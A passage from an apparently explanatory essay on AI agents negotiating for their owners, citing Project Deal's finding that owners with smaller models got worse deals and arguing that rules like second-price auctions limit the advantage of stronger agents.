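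Delegation therefore removes the gap between a person and an AI opponent only if her own agent is about as good. Otherwise, whoever has the weaker model is at a disadvantage. In Project Deal, owners represented by the smaller model sold for less and paid more. Vaccaro thinks capable agents could give professional negotiating skill to people who have no time to learn it and can't afford to hire someone, but that bargaining power will become more unequal if the people with the most resources also have the best agents.

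Rules that don't reward sophistication protect the owner of a weak agent as well as an unaided person. In a second-price auction, a small model can enter a bid of $100 as well as a large one. But someone has to adopt such rules, and the owners of the strongest agents would have the same reason to object as the parents' group in Boston did.
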